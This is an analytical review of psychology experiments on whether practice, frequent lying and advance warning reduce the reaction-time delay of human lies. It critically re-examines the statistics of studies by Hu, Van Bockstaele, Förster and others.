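Hu and colleagues write that training "eliminated" the difference between lies and truthful answers, and others have repeated the claim. Jarrett (2013), in *Lying becomes automatic with practice*, wrote on the British Psychological Society's website that the trained participants no longer took more time to lie. Mazzuca, Benassi and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects*, write that the difference disappeared.

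The trained participants still took an average of 16 ms longer to lie. The difference was not statistically significant, because a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up in about one experiment in six if there were no true delay. Chance could therefore explain the difference, but that is not evidence that the true delay is zero.

The standard error of the 16 ms average was about 11 ms. For a group of 16 people, the margin of a 95% confidence interval is 2.13 standard errors, or about 23 ms, so the values compatible with the data run from about −7 ms to 39 ms. The trained participants could therefore have been slightly faster when they lied, or they could have kept more than a third of their original delay.

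The experiment was too small to distinguish between these possibilities. If training had left a true delay of 23 ms, a group of 16 would have had only about an even chance of detecting it. Reducing the margin of error to 10 ms would have required about 75 people in the training group. Even then, the researchers could only have shown that any remaining delay was too small to matter, using a threshold set beforehand.

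Standardised effect sizes leave the same uncertainty. Hu and colleagues compared the 16 ms with the variation in people's overall speed and reported a small remaining effect (d = 0.23). Suchotzki and colleagues compared it with the variation in people's delays and got 0.36, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.87. That interval includes both zero and effects above 0.8, which are usually considered large.

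The error rates are another reason to doubt that training made lying as easy as telling the truth. Across all groups and both rounds, people answered correctly on 96% of truthful trials and 93% of deceptive ones, a highly significant difference. Neither the instruction nor the practice changed this gap significantly. Hu and colleagues suggest that accuracy was already too high to improve much. This is plausible, because a 7% error rate is only about six mistakes in a block of 90 lies, and a change in such small numbers is hard to detect. Practice may therefore have affected accuracy, but the researchers detected no increase in carelessness that would explain the faster lies.

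The evidence is much stronger for a large reduction than for a complete one. The 95% interval for the training group's reduction is about 45 to 140 ms, so even by a cautious estimate, practice and instruction together removed a good part of the original delay.

### What practice added to the instruction

The lie effect fell by 49 ms in the instruction group and by 93 ms in the training group. If the effects of instruction and practice are additive, instruction accounts for slightly more than half of the training group's improvement and practice for the remaining 44 ms.

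Hu and colleagues do not report a direct comparison of the instruction and training groups. The change in the lie effect differed across the three groups (p < .01), but that could happen if both groups had merely improved more than the control group. The remaining delay was significant after instruction and not after training, but this does not show that the two groups differed, because two results can fall on either side of the significance threshold without differing significantly from each other.

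The published averages and standard errors allow a rough comparison. In the second round, the training group's lie effect was 47 ms smaller than the instruction group's, a significant difference (p of about .02). The reductions in the lie effect differed by 44 ms between the groups, which is not significant (p of about .10) because the reductions varied a great deal from person to person. Comparing the second-round effects is reasonable, since the groups were chosen at random and started with almost the same lie effect. Practice probably added some benefit, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight benefit to one of more than 80 ms.

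Most of the training group's advantage came from faster lies. In the second round, its lies were 38 ms faster than the instruction group's, and its truthful answers were 9 ms slower. Unlike Ben's practice in the invented example, the training does not seem to have worked mainly by slowing truthful answers.

The instruction's effect is less clear. The control group's times appear only in a graph, but the overall averages imply that its lie effect was about 78 ms across the two rounds. Since that effect didn't change much between rounds, the control group probably started, by chance, with a much smaller lie effect than the other two groups. A group that starts with an unusually large lie effect by chance will tend to have a smaller one when retested, even without training or instruction. In the second round, the instruction group's lie effect was 63 ms, only about 15 ms below the control group's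 average. The training group's was 16 ms, about 62 ms below that average, which is hard to put down to chance.

Retesting alone can also lower the lie effect. Mazzuca and colleagues twice gave people a slower version of the task, in which answers took around two seconds. Three comparison groups of 16 had no training in lying between sessions. One pressed the key on the same side as a stimulus, one did a task that did not involve locations, and one did nothing. Their lie effects fell from 543 to 476 ms, from 591 to 452 ms and from 539 to 418 ms.

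None of these reductions was significant on its own, but all three groups improved, by about a fifth on average. A rough calculation that combines them gives a significant reduction (p of about .02), which suggests that retesting does make a difference. Groups of 16 can easily miss a real effect, so a non-significant result from one of them is only weak evidence that there is no effect. The same problem applies to the 16 ms in the training group.

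Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their groups were small, but argue that the results should still be stable because the effects were large. However, Suchotzki and colleagues note that small studies tend to overestimate effects, partly because they are more prone to publication bias. A large effect in a small study may therefore be partly due to luck, and a replication would test whether it is.

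### Whether liars must intend to improve

In the 2005 experiments, most of the cognitive cost of lying remained after practice. Hu and colleagues offer two reasons why their own participants improved more. One is that people lie often in daily life, so lying may already be a practised and flexible skill. That can't explain the difference, because the participants in the earlier experiments presumably lied in daily life too. The other is that the earlier participants merely repeated the task, whereas theirs were consciously trying to get faster. Hu and colleagues conclude that this intention seems to be necessary for training to work.

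Their experiment could not test this, because none of its three groups practised the lies without also being asked to improve. The evidence comes instead from a companion experiment with a different task, which Hu, Rosenfeld and Bodenhausen ran with 64 people and reported in *Combating Automatic Autobiographical Associations*.

Each participant took a copy of either an exam or a research article from a mailbox in a university department. They then did the autobiographical Implicit Association Test, which uses reaction times to work out which of two events a person has experienced. Participants sorted sentences by pressing one of two keys. In one block, sentences about what they had done shared a key with obviously true sentences, such as "I am in a lab". In the other, they shared a key with obviously false ones, such as "I am in a shop". People are normally slower in the second block, and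 the difference shows which document they took.

The researchers then divided the participants into four groups of 16 and tested them again. One group repeated the test. Another practised the difficult block three times, believing that the experimenter was interested in the passage of time. A third was told how the test worked and asked to speed up in the difficult block. The fourth received the same instructions and also practised.

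Practice without the instruction made people somewhat faster in the difficult block (d = 0.45) but did not significantly change their test scores. The test still identified which document they had taken, with an accuracy score above .85 on a scale where .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was .60 in the instruction group and .57 in the group with both instruction and practice. Neither was significantly better than guessing.

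So the intention to speed up made a large difference, and practice added almost nothing to the final result. Hu and colleagues suggest that practice mattered more in the identity experiment because the true answers were more deeply ingrained. People had known their own name nearly all their lives, but had taken the document only a short time earlier. Hu and colleagues compare this with a variant of the Stroop task, in which people needed up to 20 hours of training to reverse the usual interference.

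The explanation is reasonable, but the two tasks differ in many other ways, and no participant in either experiment did the same task with both old and new information. Given the comparison with the Stroop task, it is also a little surprising that 15 minutes of training removed most of the delay in denying one's own name.

The claim that intention is *necessary* also goes too far. In the frequent-lie experiments, the lie effect shrank when most answers were lies, even though nobody had told participants to lie faster. That reduction may have been temporary, but the training effect may have been too, because Hu and colleagues gave the training group its second test right after it had told 270 lies and did not test anyone again later.

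Hu and colleagues say that training made lying more automatic, but their participants knew exactly what the test measured and were trying hard to beat it. The participants may have concentrated more during the deceptive block without lying any more automatically. Suchotzki and colleagues classed both the instruction group and the training group as studies of countermeasures, meaning strategies for beating a lie test, rather than studies of practised lying. They argue that countermeasures can mask the mental work of lying.

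Outside the laboratory, a suspect can rehearse a false name many times but is unlikely to see their own reaction times or practise on the test the police will use. The trained participants also knew that the second test would cover the same six items, so their results cannot show whether they would have been faster at a lie they had not rehearsed.

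## Whether training on some lies makes other lies easier

A suspect who has rehearsed the lie "I was at home all evening" may still face questions that the rehearsal did not cover. Practice could make only the rehearsed lie easier (an item-specific effect), or it could make lying easier in general, including in answer to the new questions (a general effect). Hu and colleagues could not tell these effects apart because they trained and tested people on the same six items. Van Bockstaele and colleagues designed their 2012 experiment to separate them, and to find out whether the benefit of frequent lying lasts after people return to their usual rate of lying.

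### The design

The researchers gave 45 students a Sheffield lie test and analysed the results of 42, excluding three who made too many mistakes. They assigned 14 students to each of three groups: frequent-lie, control and frequent-truth. The test had 36 test questions and 36 filler questions, all about what the students had done that day. The set used as filler varied between students, so harder questions in one set could not alone explain a difference between test and filler results.

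The experiment had three phases. In the baseline phase (180 trials, including catch trials), everyone lied half the time. In the training phase (540 trials), the frequent-lie group again lied to every filler question, which brought its share of lies to 75%, compared with 50% in the control group and 25% in the frequent-truth group. The final phase was identical to the baseline. The researchers did not tell the students that the proportion of lies would change.

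Each filler question came up six times during training (216 trials divided by 36 questions), so the frequent-lie group told each of these lies six times, after telling it once at baseline. The test questions also came up six times each, but every group lied in response to each one three times and answered it truthfully three times. The training group in Hu and colleagues' experiment had much more practice, telling dozens of lies about each item.

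The final phase can show whether an effect lasts, and comparing the two sets of questions can show whether it carries over from the filler questions to the test questions. If frequent lying weakens the truth default in general, the frequent-lie group should still have a small lie effect on the test questions in the final phase. If people only learn particular false answers, the lie effect should stay small on the filler questions alone. If frequent lying only makes people ready for another lie, the benefit should disappear on both sets.

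| Lie effect in reaction times | Baseline | Training | Final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test questions** | | | |
| Frequent-lie group | 222 ms | 53 ms | 180 ms |
| Control group | 148 ms | 145 ms | 171 ms |
| Frequent-truth group | 163 ms | 239 ms | 127 ms |
| **Filler questions** | | | |
| Frequent-lie group | 111 ms | – | 24 ms |
| Control group | 226 ms | – | 131 ms |
| Frequent-truth group | 189 ms | – | 269 ms |

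There are no training figures for the filler questions because the frequent-lie and frequent-truth groups each gave only one kind of answer to them, so the difference between lying and telling the truth cannot be calculated.

On the test questions, the frequent-lie group's advantage disappeared as soon as the mix returned to normal. Its lie effect in errors fell from 4.6 percentage points to 0.6, then rose to 4.8. On the filler questions, the group ended with a lie effect of only 24 ms, and its lie effect in errors fell from 4.2 points to −0.6. Van Bockstaele and colleagues concluded that a little practice can make particular lies easier but had not changed the dominance of the truth in general.

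### How well the results support this

There is fairly strong evidence that frequent lying had a temporary effect. On the test questions, the groups differed during training but not before or after it, a highly significant pattern (p < .0005). Förster (2019), in *Searching for truth in dishonesty*, offers an explanation for why the effect vanished. Förster tested 32 people with questions adapted from the 2012 experiment and found that lying was easier in a block with mostly lies than in a block with mostly truthful answers. On the test questions, however, this benefit depended on whether the answer just before had been a lie. Such a benefit would disappear once people stopped lying frequently.

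A lasting general benefit is harder to rule out. In the final phase, the frequent-lie group's lie effect on the test questions was 9 ms larger than the control group's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −160 to 178 ms. The data are therefore compatible with a lasting benefit as large as the lie effect itself. Because people varied so much, the study would have needed about 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a lasting benefit of 50 ms.

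Everyone had already practised lying about the test questions, and had practised answering them truthfully just as often, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit. So the experiment did not include a lie that people were telling for the first time after training.

The evidence that particular lies became easier is weaker than the fall from 111 to 24 ms suggests. The control group's lie effect on the filler questions fell by 95 ms, slightly more than the frequent-lie group's 87 ms, although the control group had lied about each question half as often during training. The frequent-lie group finished lower because, by chance, it had started lower. It therefore had less room to improve, and its reduction was proportionally larger (78% compared with 42%). But the comparison is weak evidence that telling the same lie every time worked better than alternating between the lie and the truth.

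In the frequent-truth group, the lie effect on the filler questions instead rose by 80 ms, so part of the final difference between the groups arose because people found it harder to lie about questions they had kept answering truthfully. Van Bockstaele and colleagues, discussing the limits of the result in 2015, wrote that lying remained more difficult only for the questions that people had always answered truthfully in training.

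In the final phase, the trend across the three groups was significant for the filler questions (p < .01). But the groups differed somewhat at baseline, and the change in the trend between the two phases was not significant (p = .11). The published figures imply that the difference between the frequent-lie and frequent-truth groups grew by 167 ms (95% interval about −40 to 375 ms). Over the two phases together, neither group differed significantly from the control group.

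Results also varied widely between people. In the frequent-lie group, the final lie effect on the filler questions averaged 24 ms, with a standard deviation of 296 ms. With 14 people, this gives a 95% interval for the average of about −147 to 195 ms, so the practised lies may have been as fast as the truth or may have kept all of their original delay.

The errors fit the item-specific account better. On the filler questions, the trend across the groups did change significantly between the baseline and final phases (p < .05). The frequent-lie group's error gap shrank by almost 5 points on these questions but not at all on the test questions. Even this result may partly reflect chance, because the frequent-truth group's error gap on the filler questions was zero at baseline, while the other averages were all above 4 points. Its gap would probably have grown on a second test without any training.

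The paper also reports only the difference between the average times for lies and truthful answers, not the averages themselves. In the final phase, the frequent-lie group answered the filler questions truthfully for the first time since the baseline. If that slowed their truthful answers, the lie effect would have shrunk without any improvement in lying, as Ben's did in the invented example.

### What a single lie leaves behind

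Other experiments give better evidence that people learn something about the particular item they lie about. In *Binding Lies*, Pfeuffer, Pfister and colleagues (2018) showed people pictures of everyday objects and asked whether each was smaller or larger than a box. The colour of a frame around the picture signalled whether to answer truthfully or lie, and a cue before each picture showed which key meant "small" and which meant "large". Each object appeared only twice, two to seven trials apart, and the keys' meanings could change in between, so the researchers could test whether people were faster the second time if they had to press the same key as before.

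In the second experiment, with 24 people, pressing a different key the second time an object appeared made answers slower when people lied both times or told the truth both times (d = 0.62), but made almost no difference when they changed from one to the other (d = 0.11). A third experiment with 44 people gave the same pattern when the researchers changed the frame colours between the two appearances, so people were not simply reacting to a familiar colour.

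A single lie can therefore leave a memory of the response that helps with the same lie a few seconds later. This makes an item-specific effect after six or seven lies more plausible. However, the delay between lies would be much longer outside the laboratory, and the benefit was in repeating a key press, which a suspect answering aloud does not need to do.

The first experiment also supports the suspicion about slower truthful answers. People were slower to answer truthfully about an object if they had previously lied about it than if they had told the truth. If this also happens with questions, repeating a lie could shrink the lie effect by making the truth harder to tell.

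People also seem to remember that they lied. Pfeuffer and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Koranyi, Schreckenbach and Rothermund, in which people answered some interview questions honestly and others dishonestly. Later, the questions appeared on a screen just before the word "honest" or "dishonest", which people had to identify by pressing a key. After a question they had answered dishonestly, people identified "dishonest" more easily than "honest". The effect was significant only in a score that combined speed and accuracy, so it was not strong.

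Two experiments on frequent lying make it doubtful that such memories explain much of the reduction in the lie effect. Förster's participants lied about each filler question 80% of the time in one block and 20% in the other. If they had been learning particular answers, the lie effect should have differed more between blocks for these questions than for the test questions, which they lied about half the time in both blocks. The difference between the two kinds of question was not significant (p = .07).

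In the second of their 2015 experiments, Van Bockstaele and colleagues used the same 36 questions as both filler and test questions, so the frequent-lie group lied about each one roughly six times out of eight. The researchers acknowledge that learning tied to specific questions could therefore partly explain why this group showed almost no lie effect on the half of the trials without an advance hint. But on the other half, the word "LIE" or "TRUTH" appeared one second before the same questions, and the lie effect was 166 ms in the frequent-lie group and 161 ms in the control group. If the frequent-lie group had learned a false answer to each question, it should have kept some advantage over the control group on these trials too.

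### Training without lies

Lying requires people to override the first answer that comes to mind, so practice at overriding impulses unrelated to lying might make it easier. Mazzuca and colleagues tested this by having 16 people press the left key when something appeared on the right of a screen and the right key when it appeared on the left, which is harder than pressing the key on the same side. The participants did the identity task before and after this training, and their lie effect fell by about a third, from 584 to 392 ms (p = .02).

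But the three comparison groups also improved, by about a fifth on average, so only part of the reduction can come from the training. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how the lie effect changed when they used a statistical model that separated out all combinations of factors. They preferred a simpler model, which supported their hypothesis. The result is at most a hint that a more general skill can carry over to lying, and the second test came right after the training.

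### A repeated cover story and a new question

If the 2012 averages hold, a lie that someone has told about seven times would take only about 24 ms longer than the truth, compared with 111 ms at the start. A lie in answer to a question outside the rehearsed story would still take about 180 ms longer. A suspect might deny almost without delay that they left the house, but hesitate when asked about the weather that evening, which is one reason interviewers ask unexpected questions. The delay would be longest, at about 269 ms, for a suspect who had repeatedly given the true answer before changing the story.

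These figures are averages over many yes-no answers, and an interviewer could learn nothing from a single hesitation of this size. The wording of the questions never changed, so the experiment does not show whether rehearsing "I was at home" makes it easier to lie when asked "Did you go out?". Van Bockstaele and colleagues add that their questions concerned trivial matters and that some participants may have been unsure of the true answer, whereas a suspect usually knows the truth and has a lot to lose.

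The final phase followed the training after at most a short break. Van Bockstaele and colleagues suggested training people over several days to see whether lying would also become easier on new questions. Their 2015 experiments had larger groups (121 and 68 people), but took place in a single session of about 20 minutes and did not return to an equal mix of lies and truths afterwards. In the 2026 experiment by Scheuble-Cabrera and colleagues, people lied about the same plans in both rounds, so it could not show whether practice carried over to other lies. The three-session study from 2005 spread practice out, but its participants told the truth as often as they lied. None of these experiments shows whether a lie that has become easier is still easier the next day.

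## The cost of switching between lies and truthful answers

When people in the 2012 experiment went back to lying half the time, the frequent liars lost their advantage on the test questions. Van Bockstaele and colleagues suggested that the frequent liars may have had this advantage only because they made fewer switches from telling the truth to lying than the other groups did, not because they had become better at lying.

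Each switch between lying and telling the truth has a switch cost, which means the next answer is slower and more prone to error. Suppose someone answers eight questions in this order: lie, lie, truth, lie, lie, lie, truth, lie. Both truthful answers follow a lie, so both include a switch cost, but only two of the six lies follow a truthful answer. The person switches equally often in each direction, but because there are fewer truthful answers than lies, switching raises the average time for truthful answers more.

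The table shows how much this could matter. In this invented example, a truthful answer takes 1,000 ms, a lie takes 1,180 ms, each switch between the two adds 200 ms, and lies and truths come in random order.

| Share of lies | Truthful answers that follow a lie | Lies that follow a truthful answer | Average truthful answer | Average lie | Lie effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 75% | 1,050 ms | 1,330 ms | 280 ms |
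| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1,100 ms | 1,280 ms | 180 ms |
| 75% | 75% | 25% | 1,150 ms | 1,230 ms | 80 ms |

In this example, the order of the answers alone, without any learning, makes the lie effect more than three times as large in the top row as in the bottom one.

### Switching to a lie and back to the truth

The calculation assumes that the switch cost is the same in both directions. Debey, Liefooghe and colleagues tested this in *Lie, truth, lie* (2015). Their participants answered yes-no questions, switching between lying and telling the truth. The questions were about things they had done in the laboratory in one experiment and neutral facts about their lives in the other. In both experiments, switching from truth to lie slowed responses and increased errors as much as switching from lie to truth.

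Research on other tasks suggests that switch costs should be unequal. To do a hard task, people have to suppress the easier one that comes naturally, and this suppression lingers. Förster explains that returning to the easy task should therefore be harder than leaving it, so people should find it especially hard to go back to the truth after a lie. Debey, Liefooghe and colleagues explain why the costs were equal instead by proposing that a lie begins with the true answer. Liars who need the true answer in order to reverse it cannot suppress truth-telling altogether, so they have less suppression to undo afterwards. This proposal agrees with the flanking-word experiments by Debey and colleagues, although equal switch costs alone would be weak evidence for it.

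They also infer that switching does not contribute to the lie effect when people switch and repeat equally often. The switching cost then adds the same amount to the average lie and the average truthful answer, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one from the other. Switching therefore does not explain the ordinary lie effect in a balanced Sheffield lie test, though it might explain why the effect is smaller in people who mostly lie.

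Foerster, Wirth and colleagues (2016), in *The dishonest mind set in sequence*, tested how long a lie influences later answers. (Foerster is the Förster of the 2019 thesis.) People showed a clear switch cost when one question soon followed another, and a smaller one when they did an unrelated task in between. After lying, they also needed less evidence before responding in the unrelated task. In a third experiment, where people had time to prepare for the next kind of answer, the costs of switching from truth to lies and from lies to truth were no longer equal.

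The fourth experiment makes it doubtful that these costs have much to do with deception. Some participants received the usual instructions to lie or tell the truth. Others answered for two imaginary people, one who had done the same things as the participant and one who had done the opposite. Both sets of instructions required the same key presses, and the effects of switching were mostly the same. Foerster and colleagues conclude that most of what they observed comes from negation, or turning a yes into a no. A lie that requires inventing a story might produce a different switch cost.

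### A lie straight after another lie

Lying is easier when the previous answer was also a lie. In the experiment where Förster varied the share of lies between blocks, people were much slower to lie than to tell the truth after a truthful answer (d = 1.95), but slightly faster to lie after a lie (d = 0.45, p = .02). Two further experiments with new participants showed the same small reversal.

This comparison favours the lie, because after a lie, another lie is a repetition and a truthful answer is a switch. It therefore does not show that lying had become easier than telling the truth. With the invented times above, someone who has just lied takes 1,180 ms to lie again and 1,200 ms to answer truthfully. Someone who has just told the truth takes 1,380 ms to lie and 1,000 ms to answer truthfully again. The reversal appears whenever the switch cost is larger than the underlying lie effect.

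Förster's figures fit this arithmetic well. On the test questions, the lie effect was 213 ms in the block where people lied on 35% of trials and 111 ms in the block where they lied on 65%. If switching slows people equally in both directions, a switch cost of about 170 ms would account for the whole difference. The underlying lie effect would then be about 162 ms, slightly less than the switch cost, so after one lie, a second lie could be slightly faster than a truthful answer.

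Förster prefers to describe this as conflict adaptation, meaning that someone who has just overcome the tendency to answer truthfully controls it more tightly on the next question. One piece of evidence comes from an earlier experiment, in which misleading words beside a question caused fewer extra errors on a lie if the previous answer had also been a lie. A simple cost of changing tasks would not explain that. But tighter control should also help after other conflicts, and lying was no easier after people had just named the ink colour of a conflicting colour word or pressed a key on the opposite side from a square.

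### An experiment with equal numbers of switches

If unequal switching causes the truth proportion effect, the effect should disappear when every group switches equally often. Van Bockstaele and colleagues tested this in the first of their 2015 experiments. They asked 130 students questions such as "Do you live in the Netherlands?" and analysed the results of 121, leaving out nine who made too many mistakes.

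The 160 trials came in runs of ten. As in the earlier experiments, the groups differed only in how they answered the filler questions. Within each run of test questions, everyone alternated strictly between a lie and a truthful answer, so every answer after the first was a switch, whether it was a lie or the truth. The researchers left the first answer in each of these runs out of the analysis.

| | Frequent-lie group | Control group | Frequent-truth group |
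|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 40 | 43 |
| Lie effect in reaction times | 88 ms | 95 ms | 57 ms |
| Lie effect in errors | 1.5 points | 3.9 points | 7.2 points |

The lie effects in reaction times did not differ significantly between the groups, and the frequent-truth group even had the smallest one. The published figures imply that the frequent-lie group's lie effect was between 66 ms smaller and 52 ms larger than the control group's (95% interval). This interval excludes the 92 ms reduction found in the 2012 experiment.

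The errors still differed, and the researchers conclude that switching cannot be the only cause. However, the significant difference was between the frequent-lie and frequent-truth groups (p = .004). The frequent-lie group did not differ significantly from the control group (p = .22), so there is little evidence here that lying often made people more accurate liars. The frequent-truth group got 22% of its lies wrong, compared with 16% in the frequent-lie group and 18% in the control group, and it answered about 100 ms faster overall. Its members may have grown used to quick truthful answers and rushed their lies, which would explain both their small delay and their many errors.

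The design also changed more than the number of switches. In the earlier experiments, filler and test questions were randomly mixed, so frequent liars always answered the test questions while lying most of the time. Here they answered ten test questions in a row, half truthfully and half with lies, in an order that was easy to predict. Any readiness to lie could have faded within a few trials, as it seems to have in the final phase of the 2012 experiment. The result therefore fits the switching explanation, but also others in which the benefit depends on the mix of truths and lies in the last few answers.

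### Goal neglect and the announced lie

The second experiment tested one of these explanations, goal neglect, which is a lapse in keeping the current task goal active. Such lapses make people slower and more prone to mistakes, particularly if the task requires them to resist a habitual response. Van Bockstaele and colleagues describe a Stroop experiment in which De Jong and colleagues varied the pause before each new word. Conflicting words delayed people less after short pauses, which gave their attention less time to drift. People who mostly lie may likewise keep the goal of lying active and neglect the goal of telling the truth, while the reverse may happen in people who mostly tell the truth.

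If people neglect the goal, a reminder of it should help. On half of the trials, the word "LIE" or "TRUTH" appeared before the question as a reminder. On the other half, people saw only a cross beforehand and had to tell from the colour whether to lie once the question appeared. The researchers analysed the results of 68 people, who each answered 288 questions.

| Average time on test questions | Frequent-lie group | Control group | Frequent-truth group |
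|---|---|---|---|
| **Without announcement** | | | |
| Truthful answers | 1,590 ms | 1,508 ms | 1,267 ms |
| Lies | 1,607 ms | 1,705 ms | 1,578 ms |
| Lie effect | 16 ms | 197 ms | 311 ms |
| **With announcement** | | | |
| Truthful answers | 1,432 ms | 1,426 ms | 1,272 ms |
| Lies | 1,598 ms | 1,587 ms | 1,399 ms |
| Lie effect | 166 ms | 161 ms | 126 ms |

(Some lie effects differ by 1 ms from the difference between the averages because of rounding.)

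Without the announcement, the lie effect differed greatly between the three groups. With it, the groups no longer differed significantly, and all were clearly slower to lie than to tell the truth. Errors followed a similar pattern, but for them the announcement did not significantly change the differences between groups (p = .15).

### How much of the vanished cost was slower truth-telling

On the unannounced trials, the frequent-lie group lied 98 ms faster than the control group and answered truthfully 82 ms slower. Slower truthful answers therefore account for 46% of the reduction in the lie effect.

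The total reduction is much more certain than how it divides. The groups consisted of different people, some generally slower than others, so the 98 ms and 82 ms figures each have a margin of error of about 200 ms either way. The lie effect has a smaller margin, about 110 ms, because subtracting each person's truthful times from their lying times removes most of the difference in general speed.

Comparing the same people with and without the announcement avoids this problem. The announcement made the frequent liars 158 ms faster at telling the truth but only 9 ms faster at lying. It made the frequent-truth group 179 ms faster at lying but no faster at telling the truth. The control group became 118 ms faster at lying and 82 ms faster at telling the truth. So people who mostly lied were as ready to lie as if they had been told a lie was coming, but they were unprepared to tell the truth.

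Förster's experiment also compared the same people in a block with 35% lies and a block with 65% lies, completed in either order. Their truthful answers were 96 ms slower in the mostly lying block and their lies only 7 ms faster, so more than nine-tenths of the reduction in the lie effect came from slower truthful answers. This share is larger than in the comparison above partly because the baseline was a block of mostly truthful answers, in which people tell the truth unusually fast. People were also slower overall in the mostly lying block. Van Bockstaele and colleagues suggest that such slowing may occur because people stop trusting the first answer that comes to mind when it is usually the wrong one to give, and work more carefully.

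### Preparation and rarity

Van Bockstaele and colleagues conclude that goal neglect is largely responsible for the truth proportion effect and that switching plays a smaller part. Their evidence does not separate the two very well, because an announcement reminds people of the goal but also gives them a second to prepare for a switch. Switch costs are usually smaller when people have time to prepare, and explicit words such as "LIE" reduce them more than arbitrary signals do.

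The researchers acknowledge this problem but reply that the first experiment showed switching to have only a limited influence, because the difference in errors remained when every group switched equally often. But the announcement had its clear effect on reaction times, where the truth proportion effect had disappeared when the switches were equal, so the researchers are using errors to answer a question about speed. They also did not check independently whether anyone had neglected a goal. They propose repeating the experiment with reminders that do not reveal the next task, as other researchers have done in the Stroop task with words such as "fast" or "quick".

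Rarity might also explain the results. In an oddball task, people respond to one common kind of stimulus and one rare kind, and they are usually slower to respond to the rare one. For someone who mostly lies, a request for the truth is the rare stimulus. The same slowing would occur without any conflict between truth and lie, for example if the two tasks were sorting shapes and sorting colours. An announcement would weaken this effect too, because the surprise would come before the question.

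Van Bockstaele and colleagues describe a test for rarity that they had not carried out. It would compare the sequence lie, truth, truth, truth, truth, lie with the sequence truth, truth, lie, truth, truth, lie. Both contain two lies and four truthful answers, and both end with a switch to a lie. The final lie follows four truthful answers in the first sequence and only two in the second, so it should take longer in the first if rarity matters. The test would rule out a pure switch cost as the explanation, but it would not distinguish rarity from goal neglect, because people also have more time to lose track of the goal of lying during four truthful answers.

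All of these explanations attribute the small lie effect of frequent liars to their situation, without requiring that they have acquired any skill, so which one is correct matters less for the question of practice.

### Liars who also have to tell the truth

Outside the laboratory, few people lie in answer to every question. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* (Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which most liars said they mixed true and false elements. This makes a story easier to invent and harder to disprove, but the liar has to keep switching between remembering and inventing. Muñoz García and colleagues add that liars who do this must also make an extra effort to keep the account coherent.

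The reaction-time experiments suggest that lying is hardest for someone who mostly tells the truth. If a suspect describes an evening truthfully except for one hour, most of the lies about that hour will follow a truthful answer, and the suspect will have had the truth in mind for some time. A suspect who lies about the whole evening would have less trouble with each lie but more trouble with an unexpected question that calls for the truth, such as one about their date of birth. The delay on that answer could make the lies look normal by comparison.

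Van Bockstaele and colleagues recommend that a lie test include more switches and more truthful answers. Adding switches alone would not help if switching to a lie slowed people as much as switching to the truth, since lies and truths would then be slowed equally. The examiner would need to order the questions so that lies are usually switches and truthful answers usually are not. With the invented times from the start of this section, a lie after every third truthful answer would give a lie effect of 313 ms, compared with 180 ms if lies and truths simply alternated. The order would have to be hard to guess, because a suspect who expects the lie can prepare for it.

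People who are good at switching between tasks do not seem to be more convincing liars. Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues asked 400 people to argue as credibly as they could for their real opinion on one topic and then for the opposite opinion, once aloud and once in writing. The participants also did a task that required switching between judging numbers and judging letters, and their switching speed was not related to how often others believed their lies. Only fluid intelligence, measured with pattern puzzles, was related to credibility, and only for the spoken statements. But the judges read transcripts of these statements, so they could not have noticed any hesitation. Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which people who were better at switching tasks took less time to lie. Being quick at switching may shorten the pause before a lie without making the lie more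 believable.

### Practice at switching

None of these experiments shows that practice removes the switch cost. To test this, researchers would have to compare lies and truths that follow the same kind of answer with those that follow the other kind, both before and after training. The earlier practice experiments did not report this comparison. Hu and colleagues kept lies and truths in separate blocks, so their participants rarely had to switch. Participants in the three-session study from 2005 did switch, but they lied and told the truth equally often, so the lie effect would have stayed the same even if they had become much better at switching.

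The last of Förster's three experiments had the longest series of switches. In one session, 29 people answered 800 questions mixed with 800 trials of the task with the squares, and they lied in half of their answers to the questions. Averaged over the whole session, the lie effect still depended very strongly on whether people had just lied or told the truth. The cost of switching therefore cannot have disappeared early on, but Förster did not compare the beginning of the session with the end, so it may have shrunk. Nobody in these studies practised a fixed account that combined true and false statements, as a suspect with a partly true alibi would.

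## Lies prepared before the question is asked

In most of the experiments so far, people learned the question and whether to lie about it at the same moment. Liars outside the laboratory can often prepare. Schnuerch, Schmuck and Gibbons (2024), in *Cortical oscillations and event‐related brain potentials*, imagine an interrogator who begins a question with "Last Friday at 10 p.m." A guilty suspect then knows that he will have to lie before he hears the rest of the question. He may also have decided days earlier to say he was at home, and rehearsed that story many times since.

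Preparation can mean advance notice, a ready answer or a rehearsed story, and each could save the liar a different part of the mental work.

### A moment's notice

Advance notice alone doesn't seem to help much. *Reaction Time of Motor Responses in Two-Stimulus Paradigms Involving Deception and Congruity* (Vendemia, Buzan and Simon-Dack, 2005) reports three studies in which people read true and false sentences and then judged them truthfully or deceptively. Lies took longer than truths, by the same amount however prepared people were to deceive. In the 2015 experiment by Van Bockstaele and colleagues, a one-second warning reduced the control group's lie effect by less than a fifth.

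A longer warning did not remove the delay either. In *Reaction Time as an Actual and a Perceived Cue to Deception* (Brennan and Hutchison, 2025), 75 students saw the word "Lie" or "Truth" for four seconds before an experimenter read out a question such as "What is your dream car?" They still took longer to lie than to tell the truth. Every question came with this warning, so the experiment did not test whether the warning shortened the delay.

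When people know they will have to lie, they start preparing before they see the question. In an experiment by Schnuerch and colleagues, 44 people sorted words such as "couch" and "jacket" into furniture and clothing. Between one and a half and two seconds before each word appeared, a cross changed colour to show whether they should choose the right category or the wrong one. The contingent negative variation, a slow change in voltage that builds up while people wait for something they must respond to, was larger after a signal to lie than after a signal to tell the truth. Alpha waves, which weaken when parts of the brain prepare for a task, also weakened more after a signal to lie. The brain's response to the word itself still differed between lies and truths, in ways that suggest lying took extra effort despite the preparation.

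These signs of preparation may have little to do with deception. Only 80 of the 400 signals called for a lie, and people generally pay more attention to rare signals and prepare more for difficult tasks. *Neural correlates of deception*, a brain-imaging study, also separated preparing a lie from telling it and found that the two activated different frontal and parietal regions.

A warning might achieve so little because someone who knows they will have to lie, but doesn't know the question, cannot yet choose a false answer or set aside the true one.

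### From inventing an answer to recalling one

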